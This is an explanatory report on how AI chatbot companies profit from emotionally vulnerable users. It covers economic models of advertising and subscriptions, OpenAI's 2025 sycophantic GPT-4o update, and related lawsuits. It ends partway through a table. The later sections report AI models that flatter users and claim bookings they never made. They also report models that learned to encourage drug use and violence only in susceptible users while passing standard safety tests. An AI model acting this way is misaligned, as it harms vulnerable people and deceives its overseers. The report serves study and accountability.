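# Commercial incentives to exploit emotionally vulnerable users of AI assistants

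## How a chatbot company can profit from users in distress

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, has more than a billion users a week. Companion apps use the same kind of technology, but their makers sell them as friends, partners or confidants. People talk to both about debt, bereavement and illness. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the privacy of these conversations often leads people to reveal things they would not say in public. The companies get their money from subscriptions, advertising, in-app purchases and investors. Some of that income can rise when a person in trouble stays longer, pays more or follows a sponsored suggestion. The company then has a conflict of interest, because the answer that is best for the user is not the one that earns it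 the most.

### Vulnerability and exploitation

A vulnerable user is someone whose circumstances or state of mind, lasting or temporary, make them more easily harmed by a product or by pressure to use it. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes vulnerability in its *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) as a spectrum of risk along which anyone can move at any time. Poor health, life events such as a new caring role, low resilience to financial or emotional shocks, and weak literacy or numeracy all raise the risk. In October 2020, during the pandemic, the FCA's survey found that 53% of British adults had at least one of these characteristics. Many of them came to no harm, but they were more likely to be harmed if a firm took too little care.

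Exploitation means gaining from a person's vulnerability in a way that leaves that person worse off. This definition doesn't require intent, because a company can produce the same result in quite different ways.

One way a chatbot company can profit from users in distress is to deliberately identify those who are easy to take advantage of and treat them differently. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, by the economists Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi (2017), shows that a firm which knows a customer is naive becomes more willing to distort its offer to profit from that customer's mistakes, whether or not the firm faces competition. A chatbot company that stores what its users confide has better information for this than almost any other business.

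Optimisation can produce the same behaviour without anyone choosing it. A company trains a model, or tests a new feature, against a measure such as approval ratings or time spent, and keeps whatever scores well. If a small group responds very strongly, the process drifts towards what works on that group. Researchers have trained models that learned to single out susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of users.

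A company can also profit through neglect, by designing for an average user and never checking what happens to the rest. The FCA says it has seen this failing at financial firms lead to harm. Neglect is harder to excuse once the company knows about the harm. According to the leaked "Facebook files", cited in the University of Sydney article, Meta knew of serious harms, including to teenagers' mental health, and resisted changes that threatened its advertising revenue. A rule against targeting vulnerable users would not cover such a case.

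### What one more hour of use is worth

How tempted a company is to exploit users in distress depends on how it gets paid. OpenAI is a useful example because it uses nearly every revenue model. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise contracts and developer access priced by volume.

A longer conversation gives a chatbot company more places to put ads. But OpenAI says most ChatGPT campaigns now use bids tied to clicks or to outcomes such as purchases, so a long conversation may earn very little if the user doesn't click or buy anything. Someone who talks about an ex until three in the morning adds to computing costs and may never click on an ad, while someone who asks how to cover the rent may send four messages and click on an ad for a loan. Advertising therefore rewards a company for users' susceptibility to suggestion at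 least as much as for their time, which is one reason OpenAI's promise not to place ads beside conversations about matters such as grief or financial hardship is so important.

ChatGPT's ad revenue is still small. It reached an annualised $1 billion in August 2026, or less than a dollar a year for each weekly user. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put OpenAI's total annualised revenue above $40 billion that month, so ads made up about 2.5% of it.

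Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of use brings in no more revenue and adds to the company's computing costs. *Addictive Platforms*, by Shota Ichihashi and Byung-Cheol Kim (2022), models platforms that can make a service more "addictive", meaning less worth joining but harder to put down once joined. In the model, platforms that earn from attention choose some addictiveness, while those that charge a price unrelated to time spent choose none. This result favours subscriptions, but the model's customers decide only once whether to join, whereas real subscribers decide again every month. The need to secure renewals restores part of the incentive to make the service addictive, and the most profitable subscribers are those who send few messages but feel unable to cancel.

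Paid messages and virtual gifts tie a company's income to compulsive use most directly, because users pay for each one. Ichihashi and Kim mention a similar product in video games, the loot box, which sells a random virtual item and whose use correlates with problem gambling among adult players. Without a spending limit, a few users can supply much of the revenue, as happens in online gambling.

Finally, a company can raise money from investors by growing its user base. Alina Maria Stan (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion. Investors covered the gap with a $122 billion round that valued the company at $852 billion, or roughly $850 for each of its billion weekly users. This estimate is crude, because investors are also buying business contracts and future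 models. But each user brings in less than a dollar a year in advertising, and the difference explains why a company might care about return visits that earn it nothing today.

That pressure may now be shifting from user growth to revenue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026) described OpenAI as under growing pressure to justify its valuation before a public offering, and in December PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report that the company wants staff to pursue short-term revenue instead of a larger user base. It is unclear whether this shift helps vulnerable users, since a company focused on revenue is most interested in users who pay or click on ads, rather than in getting everyone to come back.

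### Advertising and subscriptions on one menu

Companies that sell both ad-supported and paid plans have to set them together, because each plan is the alternative to the others. Yuhang Ji, Fasheng Xu and Tianjun Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, built a model of this choice for a single chatbot company. For each plan the company picks a quality of answer *q*, an advertising load *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Users differ in how much they value quality, a number *θ* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a user on a given plan gets

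θ · q · (1 − δα) − T

where *δ* is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. Ads destroy quality in two ways: a sponsored recommendation may suit the user less well, and a wary user may hold back context that the assistant needs. The company collects the price plus advertising revenue of λqα + r(α − α²/2), and pays q²/2 for computing. The term with *λ* carries the central assumption, that better answers make the ads beside them more valuable.

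In one of the plotted cases (δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15), the half of users who value quality least would get nothing useful if the company could sell only subscriptions. Once it can also sell ads, only the bottom quarter gets nothing useful. Users between the 25th and 67th percentiles get a useful service with a full load of ads and are better off. Everyone above them is worse off. The top 15% never see an ad, but the company can charge them more for the same premium service because the plans in the middle get worse.

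Limiting advertising can help users, and a partial limit can help more than a complete ban. In another of their examples, with heavier damage from ads, total consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) is about 0.032 with unlimited ads, 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.049 under a cap at 78% of the maximum ad load. But where some users still get no useful service, a cap slightly below the unlimited level makes consumers worse off.

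*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms*, by Shota Ichihashi, Doh-Shin Jeon and Byung-Cheol Kim (2026), finds, by contrast, that a platform invests less in quality when ads become uniformly more profitable. The platform opens its content to more low-paying users, and each improvement in content then forces it to leave more value with the users it wants to charge. In the paper's worked example, quality falls to zero once the return on ads passes a cutoff. Whether ads fund better free chatbots seems to depend on whether better answers raise ad returns. Ji and colleagues say that industry practice motivates this assumption but doesn't prove it.

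Their model supports the best argument for advertising, which is that it gives access to people who cannot or will not pay. The model can't settle the question of exploitation, because its users differ only in how much they value quality, and each of them knows that value and picks the right plan. It doesn't include users who are lonely, in debt, or wrong about what they will do next month.

### Customers who misjudge their own future

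People often misjudge how much they will use a product. In a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song attributed about a third of social media use to habit and failures of self-control. Economists worked out how firms treat such customers long before chatbots, using examples such as hotels and credit cards.

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) gives the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which in the example cost Hilton nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival called Transparent then charges $100 with all extras free and tells everyone how Hilton's pricing works. The informed guests still book at Hilton,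 because they can take the $80 room and avoid the extras at an inconvenience worth $10. Transparent therefore gains no customers by informing them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Teaching naive customers makes them less profitable to every firm, so no firm has a reason to do it.

Firms can keep hiding extras despite competition when the share of naive customers exceeds *e/p̄*, the cost of avoiding the extra divided by the highest price the firm can charge for it. With Hilton's numbers, that share is 10/20, or one half. If naive customers learn to avoid the extra after a quarter of their purchases, the required share is four times as high, which is impossible in the hotel example because it would be more than 100%. But learning is counteracted as new naive customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new extras.

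Heidhues and Kőszegi's *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market* (2010) shows that lenders can exploit borrowers who are only slightly naive about their self-control. In the model, a borrower takes a loan and later repays it in two instalments. When the first falls due, the borrower counts the pain of the second at only a fraction *β* of its true weight, and so wants to postpone. At signing, the borrower expected a higher fraction, *β̂*. Lenders respond with a contract that is cheap for anyone who repays promptly but carries a large penalty for delay. The borrower signs expecting to repay promptly, then delays and pays the penalty, having also borrowed too much because the loan looked cheap. The lenders only break even, because competition leads them to give up the penalty income by offering better headline terms.

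Even a borrower who is very slightly too optimistic does much worse than one who is exactly right, because lenders base the penalty on the difference between how borrowers expect to behave and how they actually behave. A ban on large penalties for small delays can therefore make borrowers better off, even if it reduces lending.

Applying this to chatbots takes a small inference. Someone might download a free companion app after a breakup, expecting to need it for a few weeks, and be buying message packs a year later. The free app is comparable to the $80 room. An honest rival that warned about the message packs would mostly teach people to use the free version carefully. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because knowledge may not protect the chatbot user. An informed hotel guest brings a mobile phone, but a grieving person may know that the app is bad for them and open it anyway.

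Academics disagree about whether competition generally helps. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reviews research on designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Some scholars it covers blame concentrated markets that leave consumers no alternative. Others blame fierce competition, in which firms that don't exploit their customers lose out to firms that do. Ichihashi and Kim offer a way to reconcile these views. If users have attention to spare, a rival gives them an alternative, and platforms must become less addictive to attract them. If attention is scarce, making a platform more addictive mainly takes time from rivals, and competition makes every service worse. A person who already spends whole evenings with a chatbot seems closer to the second case.

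### The company's sum

Put together, a company that considers a feature which works on susceptible users faces a calculation like this:

change in profit = s·N·g − L·v − p·F

*N* is the number of users, *s* the share who are susceptible, and *g* the company's yearly gain from each susceptible user. *L* is the number of users who leave because of the feature, and *v* the yearly profit on each. *p* is the chance of a lawsuit, fine or scandal in a given year, and *F* its cost.

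Suppose a company has a million users, and an ordinary user spends 100 hours a year in its app. All the figures here are invented. The company adds a chatbot persona that sends affectionate messages late at night. The messages lead 20,000 users (2%) to spend an extra 200 hours each per year in the app, and 2,000 of them would otherwise have quit. Another 3,000 users find the messages creepy and leave. Each hour of use costs the company 5 cents in computing and brings in 15 cents if the app carries ads. A subscription costs $10 a month. The company estimates a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it $20 million.

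| Yearly effect (invented figures) | Advertising | Flat subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hours from 20,000 susceptible users | +$400,000 | −$200,000 |
| 2,000 of them stay instead of quitting | +$20,000 | +$230,000 |
| 3,000 other users leave | −$30,000 | −$345,000 |
| Expected legal and reputational cost | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Change in profit | +$190,000 | −$515,000 |

The first two rows make up *g*, the gain per susceptible user, which is $21 under advertising and $1.50 under subscription. The same feature makes money under advertising and loses it under subscription, mostly because the company loses $115 of yearly profit when a subscriber leaves and $10 when an ad viewer leaves.

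Neither result is robust. The subscription company breaks even if the messages retain about 6,500 of the 20,000 instead of 2,000, which is conceivable for a product that people fall in love with. The advertising company breaks even if ad income drops to about 10 cents an hour. Its ordinary user also brings in $15 a year from ads, while OpenAI averages a dollar or less across all its weekly users, many of whom see no ads. At present, OpenAI's advertising motive is probably weaker than in the table, but it will strengthen if ads earn more per hour.

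This calculation includes the harm to the 20,000 users only if they leave or sue, and people who have grown attached to a product are the least likely to leave it. A trial that measured only total hours would show a rise of about 4% and look like a success.

### What pulls the other way

Companies do have reasons, some of them strong, to leave such features out. Users who feel manipulated may leave. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) models an app whose extremely addictive content lengthens each session but discourages people from starting new ones. Competition from such an app can still push another company to show fewer ads, so it is hard to predict how the risk of losing users will restrain companies.

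Trust matters more to an AI assistant than to a news feed, because an assistant becomes less useful when people stop confiding in it. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. They also cite an experiment in which an ad label on a product that users had asked about lowered their trust in the AI. OpenAI evidently sees the risk, since it promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not change answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) objects that users cannot check this, because they cannot inspect how the company trains its models. If so, the company's fear of losing trust protects users only from abuses that become known.

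In the worked example, liability affects the result most. If the yearly chance of disaster, *p*, rises from 1% to 2%, the advertising company's $190,000 gain becomes a $10,000 loss. But *p* is the company's own guess about courts and regulators, and a young company short of cash may guess low.

Business customers give a chatbot company a reason for restraint that the formula leaves out. A company that sells to banks and hospitals has reason to fear losing those contracts over a scandal about suicidal or indebted users. At OpenAI's August 2026 figures, losing less than 3% of its other revenue would offset all its advertising revenue. A companion app that sells only to individuals lacks this restraint because it has no business contracts to lose.

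## ChatGPT in 2025: a more agreeable model and the pressure for daily users

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with or praises users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. OpenAI published a detailed account of the episode a week after the release, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) wrote another for the New York Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which draws on the paper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others only on condition of anonymity.

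### The April update

ChatGPT's default model at the time was GPT-4o. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions and tried the best few in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Four unnamed employees told the Times that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says, less specifically, that the users who tried the model seemed to like it, and that it looks at usage patterns as well as ratings in its A/B tests.

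OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand. An unnamed member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to shower users with praise. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong, but says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true only if the Slack discussion doesn't count as testing. The difference matters because it is much easier for a company to overrule a vague complaint about tone in good faith than a complaint about a named fault that its own guidelines already discouraged.

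OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI launched the update because the users' reactions were positive, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Monday OpenAI was restoring the previous version.

That previous version, a March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too flattering. The Times reports that OpenAI went back to GG anyway because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o stayed the default until August.

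HH was live for less than a week, so it can't account for most of the harm people associate with this episode. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. The Times's search can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of the chatbot's hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. OpenAI couldn't have measured this either, because it wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress at the time.

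### How thumbs-up ratings produced flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The score is a weighted combination of several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

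A small change in the weight given to thumbs ratings can make training favour flattery. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a café. In this invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings carry 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.71 to 0.69. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery on similar questions.

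A thumbs-up records how an answer feels at the time, not how the advice turns out later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If people enjoy flattery, they will reward it both in training and in the A/B test, so the test was unlikely to reveal the mistake. Only the people who tried the model by hand were looking for anything other than user approval, and OpenAI overruled them. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B results look good.

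### What OpenAI knew about its heaviest users

A month before the April update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published two linked studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. They also collected 4,076 survey replies and followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Even most of these heavy users rarely or never showed any given sign. The signs were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

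The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user for almost 28 minutes.

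Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, after adjusting for their starting levels. They also scored higher on compulsive use and on emotional dependence, which the trial measured by how much people felt they needed the chatbot and how distressed they were when separated from it. The associations were modest. Time spent had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation between people.

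It is unclear what caused what, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may both see fewer friends and talk more to a chatbot, and people who socialised little at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Jason Phang of OpenAI told Platformer that these were correlations from a preliminary study and that he didn't want to draw strong conclusions from them.

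The randomised part of the trial is more relevant to the commercial incentive. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The two voices differed only in their personality instructions, so a warmer manner seems to have added about a tenth to the time people spent. At equal time spent, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those using text. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison leaves out any harm a warmer voice does by making people talk for longer.

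The trial took place in 2024, before the more agreeable updates, and its typical participant was not much like the people in the Times's cases, some of whom talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. We can't learn from it how GG or HH affected them. But it gave OpenAI a reason to look at its heaviest users separately before releasing a model that people were more eager to return to.

### Counting users in distress

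In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. In October OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the percentages of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, using the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

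| Possible signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports about three million people a week, roughly the sum of the three rows. The true total is probably lower because, according to OpenAI, some users fall into more than one category.

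Errors in detection could matter more than the overlap. If 0.15% of users have the problem, that is 150 in every 100,000. A detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would add about 100 more. It will also miss some real cases, so the estimates could be much too high or much too low. They also count users in distress whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

Altman has said that serious problems affect a very small percentage of mentally fragile users. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI's figures are compatible with that estimate because they cover people who already show signs of a crisis, while the professionals were talking about everyone whom a constantly agreeable chatbot might push towards one.

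Clinicians who compared GPT-5's answers with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from GPT-5, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises. It still did badly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots, the problem for which good advice is most likely to reduce use of the company's product.

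### "Code Orange"

Some users found the safer model cold and said they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent all employees a message declaring a "Code Orange". He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

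The Times attributes the contents of this message to four unnamed employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. The article gives no usage figures for GPT-5 and GPT-4o, so we don't know how much less the safer model appealed to people, or whether complaints from a vocal minority had shaped Turley's view. Turley told the Times on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, and that this was controversial among staff. In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would let ChatGPT act like a friend again. Users could soon choose a "friendly" personality.

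### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had built the warmth these users missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

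ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so 0.1% could easily mean several hundred thousand people. If OpenAI counted its free users, who couldn't select GPT-4o, the share among subscribers was higher. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model and that one woman wept over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that others tried to build their own versions. The protest organisers' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and how much notice the company would give.

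These protests make it harder to say what protecting users would have meant. Withdrawing a product that people depend on can hurt them, and OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice. But a company has a commercial reason to keep attached subscribers happy, since they are the least likely to cancel. Restoring GPT-4o for paying customers fits that incentive. Retiring the model six months later goes against it, unless the newer models had become warm enough to keep the same people.

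### Time spent, return visits and motive

OpenAI says that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, and neither account of the GPT-4o episode contradicts this. The measures in those accounts are thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers, return visits and daily users. A company can pursue engagement through any of these without breaking a promise about time spent. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Times that the company does pay attention to whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a fair inference for most people, but data on return visits does not distinguish them from someone who comes back every day because ChatGPT has confirmed their belief that they live in a simulation.

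OpenAI's user figures are evidence against the idea that it set out to hook distressed users in particular. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment. Even if ChatGPT had only half as many daily users as weekly ones, and all of these attached users came back every day, they would make up 0.3% of daily users, far too few to produce the 5% increase OpenAI wanted. The count of daily users also doesn't rise when someone stays for six hours instead of one. To reach its target, OpenAI needed to make ChatGPT more appealing to tens of millions of ordinary people. The danger was that the warmth these people liked might harm vulnerable users, and that this harm would barely lower the count of daily users.

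*The Decoder*'s summary of the investigation goes further than this evidence by describing OpenAI as having optimised the chatbot specifically to boost interaction. The Times's reporting and OpenAI's admissions support the narrower claim that the company trained the model partly on users' approval, chose between versions partly by how much users liked them, and put those results ahead of its testers' doubts. If the four employees are right about HH, return visits also influenced the choice. None of this shows that anyone knew HH would harm people and wanted it anyway.

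OpenAI can less easily claim ignorance of the risks than most companies. In 2020 its staff had argued over Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology and whose users became distressed when it began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". By the time of the Code Orange message, the company also knew about the MIT studies, the failed April update and a lawsuit from Adam Raine's parents. Setting a growth target after these warnings put pressure on staff to restore the warmth that OpenAI had only just reduced for safety reasons, though it doesn't prove bad intent.

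### The lawsuits

Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and by November OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in San Francisco, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and was unreasonably dangerous. The Answer San Diego reported that OpenAI tried and failed to stop a separate federal case concerning a former tech worker who killed his mother and then himself.

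State governments then sued OpenAI as well. Florida filed its suit against the company and Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

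Private plaintiffs make the same accusation more bluntly. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of them, filed three suits that October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It says that OpenAI designed its models to exploit individual vulnerabilities to keep people talking. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports another suit, which alleges that OpenAI put engagement before safety and that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and helped her plan to murder him.

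These are allegations. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) in June that ChatGPT now directs people in difficult situations to real-world help and trusted contacts, and that the company has introduced age prediction and parental controls. Plaintiffs may win without proving why OpenAI acted as it did, since a product defect claim generally depends on the product's design and warnings.

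The states' investigation of OpenAI could settle much of what only anonymous sources have reported so far. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of states. The subpoena demands documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, according to an unnamed source in the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*.

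## An experiment in which models learned to target susceptible users

In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to train models on thumbs ratings. Without being told to, the models learned to encourage addiction and violence in the users who would reward it, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This was the first demonstration of such targeting. It came five months before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and suggested that training on thumbs ratings could do something worse than make a chatbot flatter everyone. The models were small even for 2024, so the result is evidence about a mechanism, not about how today's chatbots behave.

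### Retraining a model on thumbs ratings

The main experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. In most of the researchers' scenarios it behaved well at first. They then put it through the same cycle many times:

1. The model holds thousands of conversations with simulated users. Each starts from a different situation, written by another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
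2. A further model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely. The updated model then starts a new batch.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits a chatbot company because it needs only examples labelled good or bad, which users' thumbs ratings provide for free. Other common methods need a judgement about which of two answers to the same question is better, and companies usually pay people for those judgements. The researchers got similar results from a different method in early trials, and they attribute the results to the imperfect ratings, not the algorithm.

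Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four of the settings they built.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful the user wants to do | Encourage drug use, theft and violence, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool has failed, which users can't see | Claim a booking it never made, or talk the user out of booking |
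| Advice on actions | A user who takes a risky step, enjoys it and rates the rest of the chat highly | Leave out the risks, so that more users take the step |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse the user's views, even in favour of political violence |

In the booking setting, the model can deceive any user because users don't see the failed booking attempt. But in therapy talk, many people with a gambling problem would rate an honest answer higher than permission to gamble, so the first runs were unrealistic in assuming that every user rewards harmful validation.

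### When only 2% of users reward harmful answers

The researchers therefore repeated the therapy setting with two kinds of simulated user. Susceptible users, whom the paper calls "gameable", gave high ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful plans. The others preferred replies that were kind but set limits. A background note, similar to the memory a chatbot keeps of earlier conversations, listed some of each user's character traits. A susceptible user's note might describe someone who follows suggestions without questioning them.

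Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest appropriately. The forum post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that susceptible users got almost the same amount of harmful advice whether they were a small or a large share of the population. The researchers suspect that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data.

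The selection rule may also help the model learn to target susceptible users. Out of 1,600 conversations, 32 would involve susceptible users and 100 would count as thumbs-up. If the susceptible users gave the highest ratings, 2% of the population would supply almost a third of the examples the model learns to imitate.

In one demonstration, a trained model received the same message twice from a chef who had shouted at a colleague, snapped at his wife and wanted help with his anger. Only the character traits in the accompanying note differed. When the traits suggested he was independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they suggested he was gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

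A note that more or less labels someone gullible might make the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible. In one version, susceptible users differed from the rest only in liking red instead of blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the gullible ones, perhaps because a description of someone as gullible had made it more careful at first. A model can therefore learn to target vulnerable users without any concept of vulnerability, as long as some feature of those users goes together with high ratings for harmful answers. A company could end up with such a model without ever having labelled a customer as lonely or addicted.

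In the hardest version, susceptible users opened the conversation in exactly the same way as other users, and the model had to tell them apart by what they said next. It gave harmful replies in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of its conversations with other users.

A rough calculation shows why the quality of the cue matters. Let *q* be the chance that a user is susceptible, given everything the model can see. A harmful answer raises the expected rating if

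q · g > (1 − q) · l

where *g* is the gain in rating from a susceptible user and *l* the loss from anyone else. If *g* and *l* are equal, *q* has to exceed one half. With half of the users susceptible, even a weak hint is enough. With 2%, the evidence has to be more than 49 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from another. Traits written into a note can easily be that informative. The behaviour in the hardest version is not, since 75% against 20% is a ratio of less than four, and at 2% only about 7% of the people who got harmful replies would be susceptible. Williams and colleagues also expect those rates to change with the share of susceptible users.

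The 2% result therefore depends on the model having good information about each user. A chatbot that remembers past conversations has much more of this information than one that starts every conversation afresh. Training on paid raters' judgements carries less risk of such targeting, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

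### Why safety tests and filters missed it

The researchers gave their models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests measure how much a user's stated opinion shifts the model's answers to quiz questions, or its feedback on a piece of work. Lower scores are better on all three tests. The scores are in the peer-reviewed version of the study, which Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) published under the same title as the forum post.

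| Model in the therapy setting | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
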